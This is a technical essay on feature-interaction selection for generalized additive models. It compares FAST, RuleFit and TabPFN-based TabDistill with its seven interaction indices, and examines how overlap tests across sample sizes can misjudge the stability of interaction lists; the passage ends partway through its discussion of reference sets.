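# Stability of selected feature interactions across sample sizes as a test of explanation reliability

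## Feature interactions and explanations that list them

A machine-learning model that predicts a used car's price from its age, mileage and location may combine those inputs so that the effect of one depends on the others. High mileage might lower the predicted price of a two-year-old car more than that of a ten-year-old one. A group of inputs that act jointly like this is called a feature interaction, where a feature is one column of the data. Some methods explain a model by listing its strongest interactions, and analysts use these lists to see what the model does or to build a simpler replacement.

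Suppose that one such method selects eight interactions from 100 samples (rows of data) and eight from 500 samples, with five appearing on both lists. Counting the shared interactions is an attractive test of whether the lists are reliable because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of this kind for nine methods at sample sizes from 100 to 500. How to interpret an overlap of five out of eight depends on whether the method had a dozen interactions to choose from or a thousand. It also depends on whether the list is meant to describe the model or the world.

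### Departures from additivity

Two features do not interact if the prediction is a constant, plus a function of the first feature, plus a function of the second. Those functions can have any shape, so a curved effect is not in itself an interaction. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a small example, a table of predictions for two features and a copy of it with one cell changed:

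| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | One cell changed: x₂ = 0 | One cell changed: x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 130 |

In the additive version, each prediction is the sum of 100, a term for x₁ (0, −10 or −30) and a term for x₂ (0 or 20). Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 20 in every row. After the change, it adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the third, so the effect of x₂ now depends on x₁. No sum of a constant, a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ can produce the changed table, because any such sum has the same gap between columns in every row.

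For models with many features, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two features as interacting if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Equivalently, the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second. Similarly, a larger group interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ therefore contains three interacting pairs but no interacting triple, while x₁x₂x₃ contains an interacting triple.

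To measure the size of a departure, one first removes the main effects, meaning what each feature contributes alone, by subtracting each cell's row mean and column mean from it and adding back the overall mean. The additive table becomes all zeros. The changed table has +6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and +13.3 in the third, so altering one cell made all six nonzero.

Interaction terms can be read in contradictory ways if the main effects are not removed first. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that an effect can be moved between a model's main-effect terms and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. For example, the logical operations AND and OR on two yes/no features look like different kinds of interaction, but once the main effects are removed, both leave the same exclusive-or pattern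 with the same weight, 0.25, and opposite signs. Lengerich and colleagues therefore define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can represent.

Under that definition, an interaction's strength depends on how common each combination of values is. If all six cells of the changed table are equally common, the mean squared residual is 89. If only one row of data in ten has x₁ = 3 (and x₂ is still evenly split), it falls to 36, although the predictions are unchanged. Two samples from one population will contain slightly different mixtures of rows, so the same interaction in the same function will have a slightly different strength in each.

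### Order and the number of candidates

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so a pair has order 2 and a triple has order 3. With p features there are p(p−1)/2 pairs and p(p−1)(p−2)/6 triples. Seven features give 21 pairs and 35 triples, while fifty give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A method's candidate set is the set of interactions it can select, and methods run on the same data can have very different candidate sets.

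Jia and colleagues used three methods to select feature interactions for predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s from seven features, and took the top ten from each. FAST can select only pairs, so its list contains nearly half of the 21 possible. TabDistill, the method they propose, returned five pairs, four triples and a group of four. RuleFit, which extracts rules from tree models, listed the triple of vehicle model, age and mileage five times, so its list has only six distinct interactions. Only age with mileage and age with latitude appear on all three lists. Yet when Jia and colleagues built a predictive model from each list, the models explained 86.0, 85.1 and 85.6 percent of the variation in price on held-out cars. The lists therefore barely differ in predictive accuracy, though this is only one dataset and one split.

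Mixing orders also makes it unclear when a reported pair is correct. If the true function contains x₁x₂x₃, some benchmarks count the pair x₁, x₂ as correct. Gao and Sun examined ten standard test functions under that convention and found that 40 of the 104 "true" pairs had a strength below 2 percent of the function's spread. Of those 40, 38 came from splitting a larger group into pairs.

### Why users of additive models want a short list

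Much of the demand for interaction lists comes from the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM predicts by adding up one function per feature, plus a function for each interaction that its builder chooses to include:

g(μ) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here μ is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and g is a fixed transformation suited to the type of outcome (log-odds for a yes/no outcome, none for a price). GAMs are attractive because a person can read the whole model. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released software for a GAM called the explainable boosting machine, in which each function works as a lookup table. The user can plot a function to see how its feature moves the prediction, and each prediction is the sum of the values looked up.

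Interaction terms can make a model harder to interpret. A single-feature function can be plotted as a curve and a pair as a heat map, but a triple needs a stack of heat maps. Even with pairs alone, 50 features would give 1,225 heat maps, too many to serve as an explanation. According to InterpretML's documentation, users should set the number of interactions mainly by what they can interpret, since too many make the model harder to read.

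A short list of interactions is always easier to read than a long one, and on some datasets it also predicts better. On a dataset of 10,459 credit applications with 23 features, Gao and Sun added all 253 feature pairs to an additive model, and its error on new applications (log loss) rose from 0.551 to 0.592. Adding only the two pairs that their own method selected left the error at 0.551. On French motor insurance data, however, adding all 36 pairs improved the model, and a list of about 12 gave 90 percent of the improvement.

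### Scoring, ranking and selecting

A method that produces such a list scores each candidate interaction, ranks the candidates by score, and then decides how many to keep. Each step can change the result.

Two scores can produce different lists of interactions from the same data and the same model's predictions. The H² statistic of Friedman and Popescu is the share of two features' joint variation that their main effects fail to capture. For the changed table above, it is 89 divided by the total variation of 389, or 0.23. Gao and Sun use the undivided 89 as their score. If x₂ had a much larger main effect, H² would shrink but the undivided score would not change, so H² tends to rank real interactions lower when the features are also important individually. It can also rank pairs of irrelevant features too high, because for them it divides one near-zero number by another. Gao and Sun applied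 both scores to the same fitted models on twelve functions with known interactions. The undivided score placed 88 percent of the true pairs in its top 15, and H² placed 48 percent.

For the last step, the simplest rule is to keep the top k. It always returns k interactions, even from a model that has none worth reporting, and with k = 8 it keeps the eighth candidate and drops the ninth however close their scores are. A threshold on the score lets the length of the list vary, but someone has to choose the threshold. A statistical test derives the cutoff from the scores to expect if there were no interactions, and it may return an empty list. To simulate those scores, Friedman and Popescu fit a purely additive model, shuffle its errors among the rows to create artificial outcomes that contain no interaction, refit the full model to many such datasets, and record the resulting scores. As Gao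 and Sun put it, a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair because it also fits noise, so these scores are not zero.

Some methods explain one prediction at a time, so their output is local. They might report, for example, that one car's predicted price depended jointly on age and mileage. Producing a global list, which covers the whole dataset, means choosing how to pool thousands of these local results. TabDistill counts how often each interaction is reported across all rows and keeps the k most frequent. Averaging the sizes of the local scores instead can reverse the order. If one pair appears in 60 of 100 rows with a score of 1 and another appears in 20 rows with a score of 10, counting ranks the first pair higher (60 to 20), while averaging over all rows ranks the second higher (2.0 to 0.6). H² avoids pooling local scores by averaging the predictions before it computes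 any score, but an interaction that raises predictions in one subgroup and lowers them in another can then cancel out.

### What a list can be a list of

Even if the interactions are scored and selected correctly, the list could describe the fitted model, the interactions that the learning algorithm tends to find regardless of the sample, or the process that generated the data. The same list can be true of one of these and false of another.

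Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, worked out this distinction for two common summaries of single features. For a fixed model, the only uncertainty in such a summary comes from averaging over a limited number of rows. Refit the model on fresh data and the summary moves, because the model itself has changed; the average over many refits describes the learning algorithm. The data-generating process has its own version of the summary, the one that would result from applying the same calculation to the true function. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, state the relation compactly:

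expected squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the scatter of the refits around their average, and bias is the distance from that average to the truth. Both definitions also apply to the score of any one interaction. They fit a selected list less well, because a small shift in two scores can swap one entry for another.

The analyst with two lists of eight interactions has fitted two models, one on 100 rows and one on 500. Each list may describe its own model perfectly. In that case, the three entries that changed reflect a difference between the models, and they show that the algorithm's selection had not stabilized at 100 rows.

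An algorithm can find the same interaction every time even if the interaction doesn't exist in the data-generating process, usually because features are correlated. Gao and Sun simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ truly interact, and added a noisy copy of each, with correlation 0.9. Their method keeps a pair only if a second model, trained on separate data, reproduces its pattern. With boosted trees, it returned the true pair and two false ones involving the copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The tree models do contain the false interactions, and boosted trees learn them again on new data, but the function that generated the outcomes does not contain them. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial ones.

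Which of these matters depends on the reader. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for explanations that credit single features in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the bank's actual model, including its quirks. On real loan data, following an explanation that credits only the features the model uses lowered applicants' predicted risk of default much faster than following one that spreads credit across correlated features. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in any particular model. For this case, Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression data and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The explanation that spreads credit recovered more of the 40.

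## How the compared methods choose interactions

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions. Two older methods, FAST and RuleFit, each fit their own model to the data and use it to find interactions. The other seven are versions of TabDistill, which extracts interactions from a large pretrained model. These versions differ only in the formula they use to score each group of features.

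### FAST

FAST starts with an additive model that has one function per feature and no interactions. It then looks for pairs of features that predict the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the model's predictions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues reasoned in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) that the additive model has already captured what each feature contributes alone, so a pair that still predicts the residuals probably interacts.

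Fitting a proper two-feature function to every pair would take too long, so FAST fits a very crude one. It makes one cut on each feature, which divides the rows into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual within each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one that removes the most squared error. The amount removed is the pair's score, a sum over the four quadrants:

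score = Σ (sum of the quadrant's residuals)² / (number of rows in the quadrant)

In the earlier table, one changed cell made x₁ and x₂ interact. If the data have one row per cell, the residuals are +6.7 and −6.7 at x₁ = 1 and again at x₁ = 2, and −13.3 and +13.3 at x₁ = 3, so the squared errors add up to 533. A cut between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 3 leaves identical residuals within each quadrant and removes all 533. A cut between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2 puts different residuals in the same quadrant and removes only 133. The pair's score is the larger reduction, 533.

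The formula needs only sums and counts, so FAST doesn't have to go back to the data for each combination of cuts. It sorts each feature's values into bins, fills one table of running totals per pair of features, and gets the sums and counts from that table. On 10,000 rows with ten features, it ranked all the pairs in under a second. Grove, a very accurate alternative that trains models with and without each interaction, took almost a week.

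FAST returns only pairs because it computes its score from two cuts, one per feature, and the four quadrants they form. A triple would need three cuts and eight boxes. InterpretML's *measure_interactions*, the current implementation, allows 32 bins per feature by default, which makes 961 combinations of cuts for a pair and 29,791 for a triple. FAST can pick up an interaction among three features only through its effects on pairs, and some three-feature interactions have no such effects. For example, if the outcome is 1 when an odd number of three independent, evenly split yes/no features are "yes", FAST cannot detect the interaction at any sample size.

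The most careful form of the procedure adds the best pair to the model, refits, and scans the new residuals. For large datasets, Lou and colleagues propose ranking all pairs once, on the residuals of the additive model, and taking the top K. Any redundant pairs among the top K then stay in the list.

This scan is deterministic. The same rows with the same residuals produce the same ranking, and the InterpretML function has no random seed. Randomness enters earlier, when the additive model is trained. Nori and colleagues train theirs by boosting, which makes many small corrections, each to one feature's function, and by bagging, which fits several copies of the model to random draws of the rows and averages them. Different draws leave slightly different residuals.

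Sample size matters more. If the residuals were pure noise with variance σ², the expected score for any one choice of cuts would be about 4σ², regardless of the number of rows. Choosing the best of 961 combinations raises the expected score. A real interaction adds an amount proportional to the number of rows, so its score may be within the range of the noise scores at 100 rows and well above that range at 10,000.

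Lou and colleagues tested FAST on random functions with known interactions. With ten features and a million rows, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed a million rows or more to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In another test, with 10,000 rows and 11 true pairs, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top but placed a false pair above the eleventh. The residual patterns of the false pair and the eleventh true pair were about equally strong, so a slightly different sample could easily have reversed their order.

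Correlated features can cause FAST to select false interactions. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature, x₆, highly correlated with x₁, FAST could select the false pair (x₂, x₆) because x₁ and x₂ interact. Further boosting quickly reduced the false pair's weight in the final model. An overlap test doesn't reflect this correction because it compares the lists FAST produces before the final model exists.

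### RuleFit

RuleFit takes its interactions from decision trees. A decision tree divides the rows by a condition on one feature, divides each part again, and so on. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu turn every node below the top of a tree into a rule, which joins all the conditions on the path to that node. Suppose a tree splits cars at an age of three years and then splits the newer ones at 40,000 km. It yields four rules:

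- age < 3
- age ≥ 3
- age < 3 and mileage < 40,000
- age < 3 and mileage ≥ 40,000

A tree with t end nodes yields 2(t − 1) rules, so a few hundred trees yield thousands. RuleFit treats each rule as a new yes/no feature and fits a linear model to all of them, together with the original features. It chooses the coefficients a to minimize

prediction error + λ Σ |a|

The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. According to Friedman and Popescu, it typically removes 80 to 90 percent of the model's terms.

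They then rank the surviving rules by importance, |a| √(s(1 − s)), where a is the rule's coefficient and s is its support, the share of rows that satisfy it. Jia and colleagues ranked the rules by support alone. The package they used, imodels' *rule fit*, also sorts by support when it displays a fitted model, although it can calculate the importance. Ranking by support can put a much less important rule first. For example, a rule with a coefficient of 0.1 that holds for 90 percent of rows has an importance of 0.03, and it would rank above a rule with a coefficient of 2 that holds for half of them and has an importance of 1. Ranking by support also favors smaller groups of features, because adding a condition to a path can only reduce the number of rows that qualify.

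Several rules can use the same group of features, because each rule defines one region and the same features can define many. The last two rules in the example both use age and mileage, and other trees will add rules with other thresholds. As a result, a single triple of features filled five of the ten places on RuleFit's list for the Fiat 500 data.

Two features can appear in the same rule without interacting. If the last two rules in the example have equal coefficients, their sum is a multiple of the rule "age < 3", and mileage drops out. Friedman and Popescu warn about this and look for interactions in the complete fitted function, a check that is missing when interactions are listed directly from the rules.

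RuleFit has more sources of randomness than FAST. It grows each tree on a random subset of the rows. Tree size is also random, so some trees are too small to contain any interaction, while others produce rules with many features. The imodels implementation sets no random seed by default, so two runs on the same rows can return different lists. Its default trees have four end nodes on average, and it limits the final model to about 30 terms, including single features.

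Jia and colleagues describe the trees as a random forest, whose trees grow independently, while the package's documentation describes gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the ones before it. In both cases, a few different rows in a small sample can change a tree's first split, which changes every rule below it. The lasso then selects from many nearly identical rules, and small differences in the data can determine which ones it keeps.

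### Tabular foundation models

TabDistill replaces the purpose-built model with a general one. Its algorithm has four steps:

1. Give the labeled dataset to TabPFN-2, a pretrained model for tables.
2. For each row, use an explanation method called SPEX to find the interactions behind the model's prediction.
3. Pool the interactions from all the rows and count how often each one appears.
4. Return the k most frequent.

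TabPFN-2 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained once on many tables, which users can then apply to new tables without further training. Its developers trained it only on synthetic tables. The network receives a table with some of the outcomes hidden, and training adjusts its weights so that it predicts them from the other rows. The trained network can then predict missing outcomes in a new table from that table's other rows.

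To predict a car's price, a user gives TabPFN the whole table of cars with known prices, plus the new car. The network processes all of this as a single input and outputs a prediction. This technique is called in-context learning, and a language model can use it to continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. The network's weights do not change, so "fitting" TabPFN means supplying the table. TabPFN-2 accepts up to 10,000 rows and 500 features.

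TabPFN-2 uses the same pretrained parameters for a 100-row table as for a 500-row one, whereas a boosted-tree model is trained from scratch on each. Some of the agreement between the interactions TabPFN-2 selects from small and large samples could therefore come from pretraining instead of the data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that TabDistill inherits the underlying model's biases and can pass on its spurious interactions.

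### Masking and the value function

SPEX treats the model as a black box. It masks some of the features in one row and records how the prediction changes. The value function f(S) is the prediction when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the rest are masked. A row with n features has 2ⁿ possible masks, so seven features give 128 and nine give 512.

Masking is simple in text, where a special token can replace a word. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which was designed mainly for language models, masks words this way. Tables have no such token. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) mentions two general options: averaging the prediction over other values of the feature, or retraining the model without it. Retraining is unusually easy for an in-context model, because it only requires supplying the table again without that column.

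Averaging also requires choosing how to draw the values that replace masked ones. The *shapiq* software (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) offers both marginal replacement, which ignores the kept values, and conditional replacement, which takes them into account. If mileage is masked for a one-year-old car, marginal replacement may insert 200,000 km, a combination that hardly exists in the data. Conditional replacement avoids this but lets age carry information about mileage, so the two methods can give different interactions for the same model and row. *Interpretability*, a guide from TabPFN's maker Prior Labs, measures effects relative to the mean prediction. Jia and colleagues do not specify what replaces a masked value in TabDistill.

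The data sample affects this step too. Replacement values usually come from the available rows, so a smaller sample gives a noisier average for every mask.

### How SPEX finds interactions

Any value function can be written as a Fourier expansion, a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each group of features T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are kept. Each group adds its coefficient to the prediction when that number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. If all 2ⁿ masked predictions are available, the coefficients follow directly:

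F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

The weight of 0.25 that Lengerich and colleagues found for both AND and OR, with opposite signs, is a coefficient of this kind.

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, too many to run the model on each. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and recovers those from a much smaller set of masks.

SPEX first sorts the groups of features into bins by a random rule. Using a set of masks that matches the rule, it can calculate the sum of the coefficients in each bin without knowing them individually. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient, and the sum for such a bin is close to that coefficient's value. The group that the coefficient belongs to is still unknown.

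To identify which features a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain features flipped in every mask, so that kept features become masked and masked ones kept. A flip reverses the sign of the coefficient F(T) if it involves an odd number of the features in T. If a bin's sum changes sign when age and location are flipped separately, but not when mileage is flipped, the large coefficient belongs to the pair of age and location.

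Kang and colleagues find the features in a group by flipping sets of features taken from an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of features, and the method tolerates some wrong signs. Flipping one feature at a time would take n repetitions, and one misread sign would give the wrong group. With their settings, the method is certain to recover the group if the number of features in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

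SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. Because it sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways, removing one from a crowded bin often exposes another. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. The recovered coefficients form a surrogate, a short formula that approximates f.

Most of this machinery is unnecessary for the tables in the 2026 comparison. Jia and colleagues used datasets with fewer than ten features and a query budget of 500 masked predictions per row. Eight features have only 256 possible masks, so the budget could cover all of them. Nine features have 512 masks, but only 130 coefficients for groups of up to three features (counting the constant). Kang and colleagues note that ordinary lasso regression can estimate the coefficients directly when there are so few.

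The random choice of masks should therefore matter little at 500 queries. At 100 queries, a nine-feature table has more unknown coefficients than predictions, and the result depends more on which masks are used and on the sparsity assumption.

### The seven indices

An interaction index converts the expansion into one score per group. Most of the seven build on a quantity that Fumagalli and colleagues call the discrete derivative. For features i and j, with the features in T also kept, it is

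f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T)

This is the joint effect of revealing i and j, minus the individual effects of revealing each one alone. For larger groups, the same alternating signs apply across all their subsets. The result generally depends on T, and the indices differ mainly in how they combine the results for different T.

The Möbius index uses only the case in which every feature outside the group is masked. Its score for a group S, written m(S), is

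m(S) = Σ (−1)^(s−l) f(L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S, and s and l are the numbers of features in S and L. Adding up m over all the subsets of any set of kept features gives back the prediction for that mask.

Kang and colleagues derive the other scores from m and F. In the table below, each sum runs over the groups T that contain S (S itself included), t is the number of features in T, ℓ is the largest order the user asks for, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

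| Index | Score of group S |
|---|---|
| Möbius | m(S) |
| Fourier | F(S) |
| Banzhaf (BII) | Σ m(T) / 2^(t−s), which equals (−2)^s F(S) |
| Shapley interaction (SII) | Σ m(T) / (t−s+1) |
| Shapley-Taylor (STII) | m(S) if s < ℓ; Σ m(T) / C(t, ℓ) if s = ℓ |
| Faith-Banzhaf (FBII) | (−2)^s Σ F(T), over T with t ≤ ℓ |
| Faith-Shapley (FSII) | m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · s/(ℓ+s) · C(ℓ, s) · Σ m(T) C(t−1, ℓ) / C(t+ℓ−1, ℓ+s), over T with t > ℓ |

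BII is the unweighted average of the discrete derivative over every set of other kept features. SII gives each set size the same total weight, so each very small or very large set counts for more because there are fewer of them. STII leaves groups below the maximum order at their Möbius scores, and divides the score of each interaction above the maximum order equally among the maximum-order groups inside it.

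FBII and FSII both assign scores to groups of up to ℓ features so that sums of the scores reproduce f as closely as possible in squared error. FBII weights all masks equally. FSII gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features, and it requires an exact match when everything is masked and when nothing is. With seven features, FSII gives a mask that keeps one or six of them ten times the weight of a mask that keeps three or four.

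### An example with three features

Suppose a model predicts the price of a nearly new car from its age, mileage and location. The value function, in hundreds of dollars above the prediction with everything masked, is:

| Features kept | f |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| age | 10 |
| mileage | 10 |
| location | 0 |
| age, mileage | 10 |
| age, location | 13 |
| mileage, location | 11 |
| all three | 26 |

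When location is masked, age and mileage are redundant. Each alone raises the prediction by 10, and together they still raise it by 10, so the discrete derivative is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10. When location is kept, the derivative is 26 − 13 − 11 + 0 = +2. The Möbius score is the derivative with location masked, −10. BII averages the two derivatives and gives −4. STII with a maximum order of two gives the first derivative twice the weight of the second, so its score is −6.

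The same calculations for the other groups give these scores, with a maximum order of two for STII, FBII and FSII:

| Group | Möbius | STII | BII, SII, FBII, FSII | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age, mileage | −10 | −6 | −4 | −1.00 |
| age, location | 3 | 7 | 9 | 2.25 |
| mileage, location | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1.75 |
| all three | 12 | none | 12 (BII and SII only) | −1.50 |

The indices give three different orders when the pairs are ranked by absolute size. The Möbius index ranks age with mileage first, STII ranks it second, and the four indices in the next column rank it last. An analyst choosing the top two pairs would get a different set from BII than from Möbius or STII, although all the scores describe the same eight predictions.

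A pair's BII score is always four times its Fourier coefficient, so both methods rank the pairs in the same order. For a triple the factor is minus eight, so BII ranks the triple above every pair, while Fourier ranks it below two of them. A Fourier list will therefore tend to contain smaller groups than a BII list from the same surrogate.

The four indices that share a column give single features different scores, but this does not affect lists of interactions. Age, for instance, scores 9.5 under BII, 10.5 under SII, 7 under FBII and 8 under FSII.

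With four features, all seven indices can give different values. The next table uses a maximum order of three and a value function with a single Möbius term, of size 1, for the group of all four features. The prediction is therefore 1 when all four features are kept and 0 otherwise.

| Index | Score of each pair | Score of each triple |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 |
| STII | 0 | 1/4 |
| FBII | −1/4 | 1/2 |
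| FSII | −1/5 | 1/2 |
| BII | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SII | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fourier | 1/16 | −1/16 |

A four-way interaction therefore raises the scores of the pairs it contains under BII and SII, and lowers them under FBII and FSII. The negative pair scores offset the scores of the triples, which would otherwise overstate the prediction when three features are kept.

The choice of index depends partly on its purpose. Muschalik and colleagues prefer the Shapley-based family for explaining predictions because its scores can be made to add up to the prediction. In the car example, the scores for all single features and pairs sum to 26 under both STII and FSII, but to 23 under FBII. This property matters less for TabDistill, which needs only a ranking, and Jia and colleagues made FBII the default after it performed well in their predictive tests.

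Noise is a better reason to expect the indices to differ in stability. Suppose a row has seven features, giving 128 possible masked predictions, each with independent noise of variance σ². A pair's Möbius score combines four of these predictions, so its noise variance is 4σ². Its BII score averages over all 128, so its noise variance is σ²/8. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion for SPEX partly because small errors in f stay small in the Fourier coefficients but can grow in the Möbius calculation. The gap may be narrower in practice, because SPEX derives the Möbius scores from its surrogate, which leaves out most small coefficients.

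### From thousands of rows to one list

TabDistill's counts depend on how many interactions SPEX reports per row, which the published algorithm doesn't specify. If SPEX reported every group with a nonzero score, BII and Fourier would always produce the same counts, since one is a multiple of the other. Jia and colleagues got different results for the two, so the software probably keeps only the highest scores in each row, or else the BII and Fourier runs used different random masks.

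Jia and colleagues set the maximum interaction order at three. If the surrogate contained no larger groups, Möbius, STII, FBII and FSII would give identical scores, and BII and SII would agree on every pair and triple. However, the results differ for all seven indices. The surrogate may have kept some larger groups, as the group of four on the Fiat 500 list suggests. Separate random masks could also explain the differences, in which case part of the difference between the indices is just variation between runs.

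Explaining the same rows that TabPFN-2 receives as context could also distort the scores. *Pocket Foundation Models*, which studies how to compress such models into faster ones, reports that an in-context classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class when it scores a row already in its context, and treats this as leakage of the known label. If this jump in probability occurs only when no feature is masked, it changes one of the 2ⁿ predictions and shifts every Fourier coefficient by the same small amount (1/128 of the jump for seven features), which would hardly affect which groups stand out. The distortion could matter more if a row with one or two masked features still triggered the jump.

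TabDistill uses the sampled rows both as context for the model's predictions and to count how often SPEX reports each pair. Counting alone introduces sampling error. If SPEX reports a pair for half of all possible rows, the pair's share in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a sample of 500. Two pairs with true shares of 50 and 46 percent can easily swap ranks in the smaller sample.

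A larger query budget allows more queries per row, which makes each row's explanation more accurate but adds no new data. Jia and colleagues say their stability test varies "the number of samples used to identify interactions", but they also refer to the same numbers, 100 to 500, as SPEX query budgets. FAST and RuleFit make no such queries, so for them a sample can only be a row of data. For the seven versions of TabDistill, the wording suggests that a sample is a masked prediction, in which case the test keeps the dataset fixed.

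## Measuring overlap with a large-sample reference

An overlap test runs a selection method on a small sample and checks how many of the selected interactions also appear in a reference set. Jia and colleagues ran one on regression datasets from TabArena, a public collection of benchmark tables:

1. Run the method with 500 samples and keep its top eight interactions as the reference set.
2. Run it with 100, 200, 300 and 400 samples, and keep the top eight each time.
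3. At each size, count how many of the eight are in the reference set and divide by eight.

The published overlaps include values such as 0.58, which is not a multiple of one eighth, so they must be averages over datasets or repeated runs.

This outline does not specify what counts as a sample, whether the small sample is part of the large one, what the reference set represents, or how to score lists that are similar but not identical. An overlap of 0.6 can be good evidence of stability or close to what noise alone would produce, depending on these choices.

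### Data rows and model queries

The samples in such a test can be rows of data or model queries. If the lists of selected interactions from 100 and 500 rows differ, the model itself may have changed, whereas a difference between the lists from 100 and 500 queries means that 100 queries were too few to explain the model.

The number of distinct queries is also limited. A seven-feature row has only 128 masks, so any two budgets that cover them all should produce the same scores and the same list. Rows have no such limit, since a new row can always change the model.

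Rows are used both to train the model and to supply the cases to explain, and a test can vary the rows for one use without changing those for the other. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *MCIR*. Their method, also called MCIR, ranks single features by how much each one reveals about the model's output beyond what its most closely related features already reveal. On smartphone sensor data with 561 features, they trained one random forest on 7,352 rows and another on half of them. Accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.7 percent, but the two top-30 lists shared 23 features. In a separate test, they kept the model fixed and scored the features on fewer rows, and 17 of the top 20 matched. Sengupta and colleagues don't count the retraining result as evidence about explanations from small samples, because the two lists describe different models.

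TabDistill uses the same rows as context for TabPFN-2 and as the data to explain. An experimenter could separate the effect of context size from the effect of the number of rows explained by giving TabPFN-2 all 500 rows as context and explaining only 100 of them.

The meaning of "sample" matters most when comparing methods. If the samples were rows for FAST but queries for TabDistill, then FAST used less data, while TabDistill used all the data and only produced a rougher explanation of the same model. Equal overlaps would therefore not mean that the two methods were equally stable.

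### Samples that share rows

If the 100 rows of the small sample are also among the 500 rows of the large one, the two lists come partly from the same data, and this alone makes them more alike. Suppose that each candidate's score is an average over rows. The score from m rows and the score from a larger sample of M rows that includes them then have a correlation of

√(m/M)

even if the scores contain nothing but noise. The correlation is 0.45 for 100 rows inside 500 and 0.89 for 400 inside 500. For separate samples it is zero.

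Overlap can be much higher when the small sample is part of the large one, even if every score is pure noise. With seven features, there are 21 candidate pairs, and two top-eight lists from separate samples of noise have an average overlap of 0.38. If the small sample is drawn from the large sample's 500 rows and the noise is normally distributed, the average overlap is about 0.56 with 100 rows and about 0.8 with 400. An overlap that climbs steadily toward 1 therefore does not prove that the method is finding anything. Jia and colleagues do not say whether their smaller samples were subsets of the 500.

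Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*, measured how much shared data matters in practice. They studied methods that select 100 genes out of 12,065 to predict whether breast cancer will return, using four datasets of 125 to 286 patients. They compared the gene lists in three designs:

- two subsets of a dataset that share 80 percent of their patients
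- two halves of a dataset with no patients in common
- two complete datasets from different groups of patients

The separate halves gave results much like those from different datasets, but the subsets with shared patients did not. For example, one method repeatedly discards the genes that contribute least to a classifier. Merging its gene lists from 50 random redraws of the data seemed to make it more stable when the subsets shared 80 percent of their patients, but this gain disappeared when the subsets shared none. Haury and colleagues concluded that the 80 percent design can be untrustworthy and that separate halves are the best guide to how a method will behave in a new study.

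Using separate samples leaves fewer rows for each one. This can matter because some methods had a higher overlap between complete datasets than between halves of a dataset, which Haury and colleagues attribute mainly to the larger samples. Comparing a sample of 100 rows with a separate reference sample of 500 rows takes 600 rows in total. The Fiat 500 dataset, with 1,538 cars, would be large enough.

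All three designs compare samples of similar size, so they measure how much a list varies from sample to sample. Comparing 100 rows with 500 also reflects systematic changes as the sample grows. For instance, a method might list more triples once it has enough data to detect them. It could return nearly the same list from any two samples of 100 rows, even if those lists overlap little with its list from 500.

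### What the reference set stands for

The most convenient reference is the method's own list at the largest sample size, because it requires no knowledge of the right answer. At that size the list is compared with itself, so every method scores 1.00 at 500 samples regardless of its reliability.

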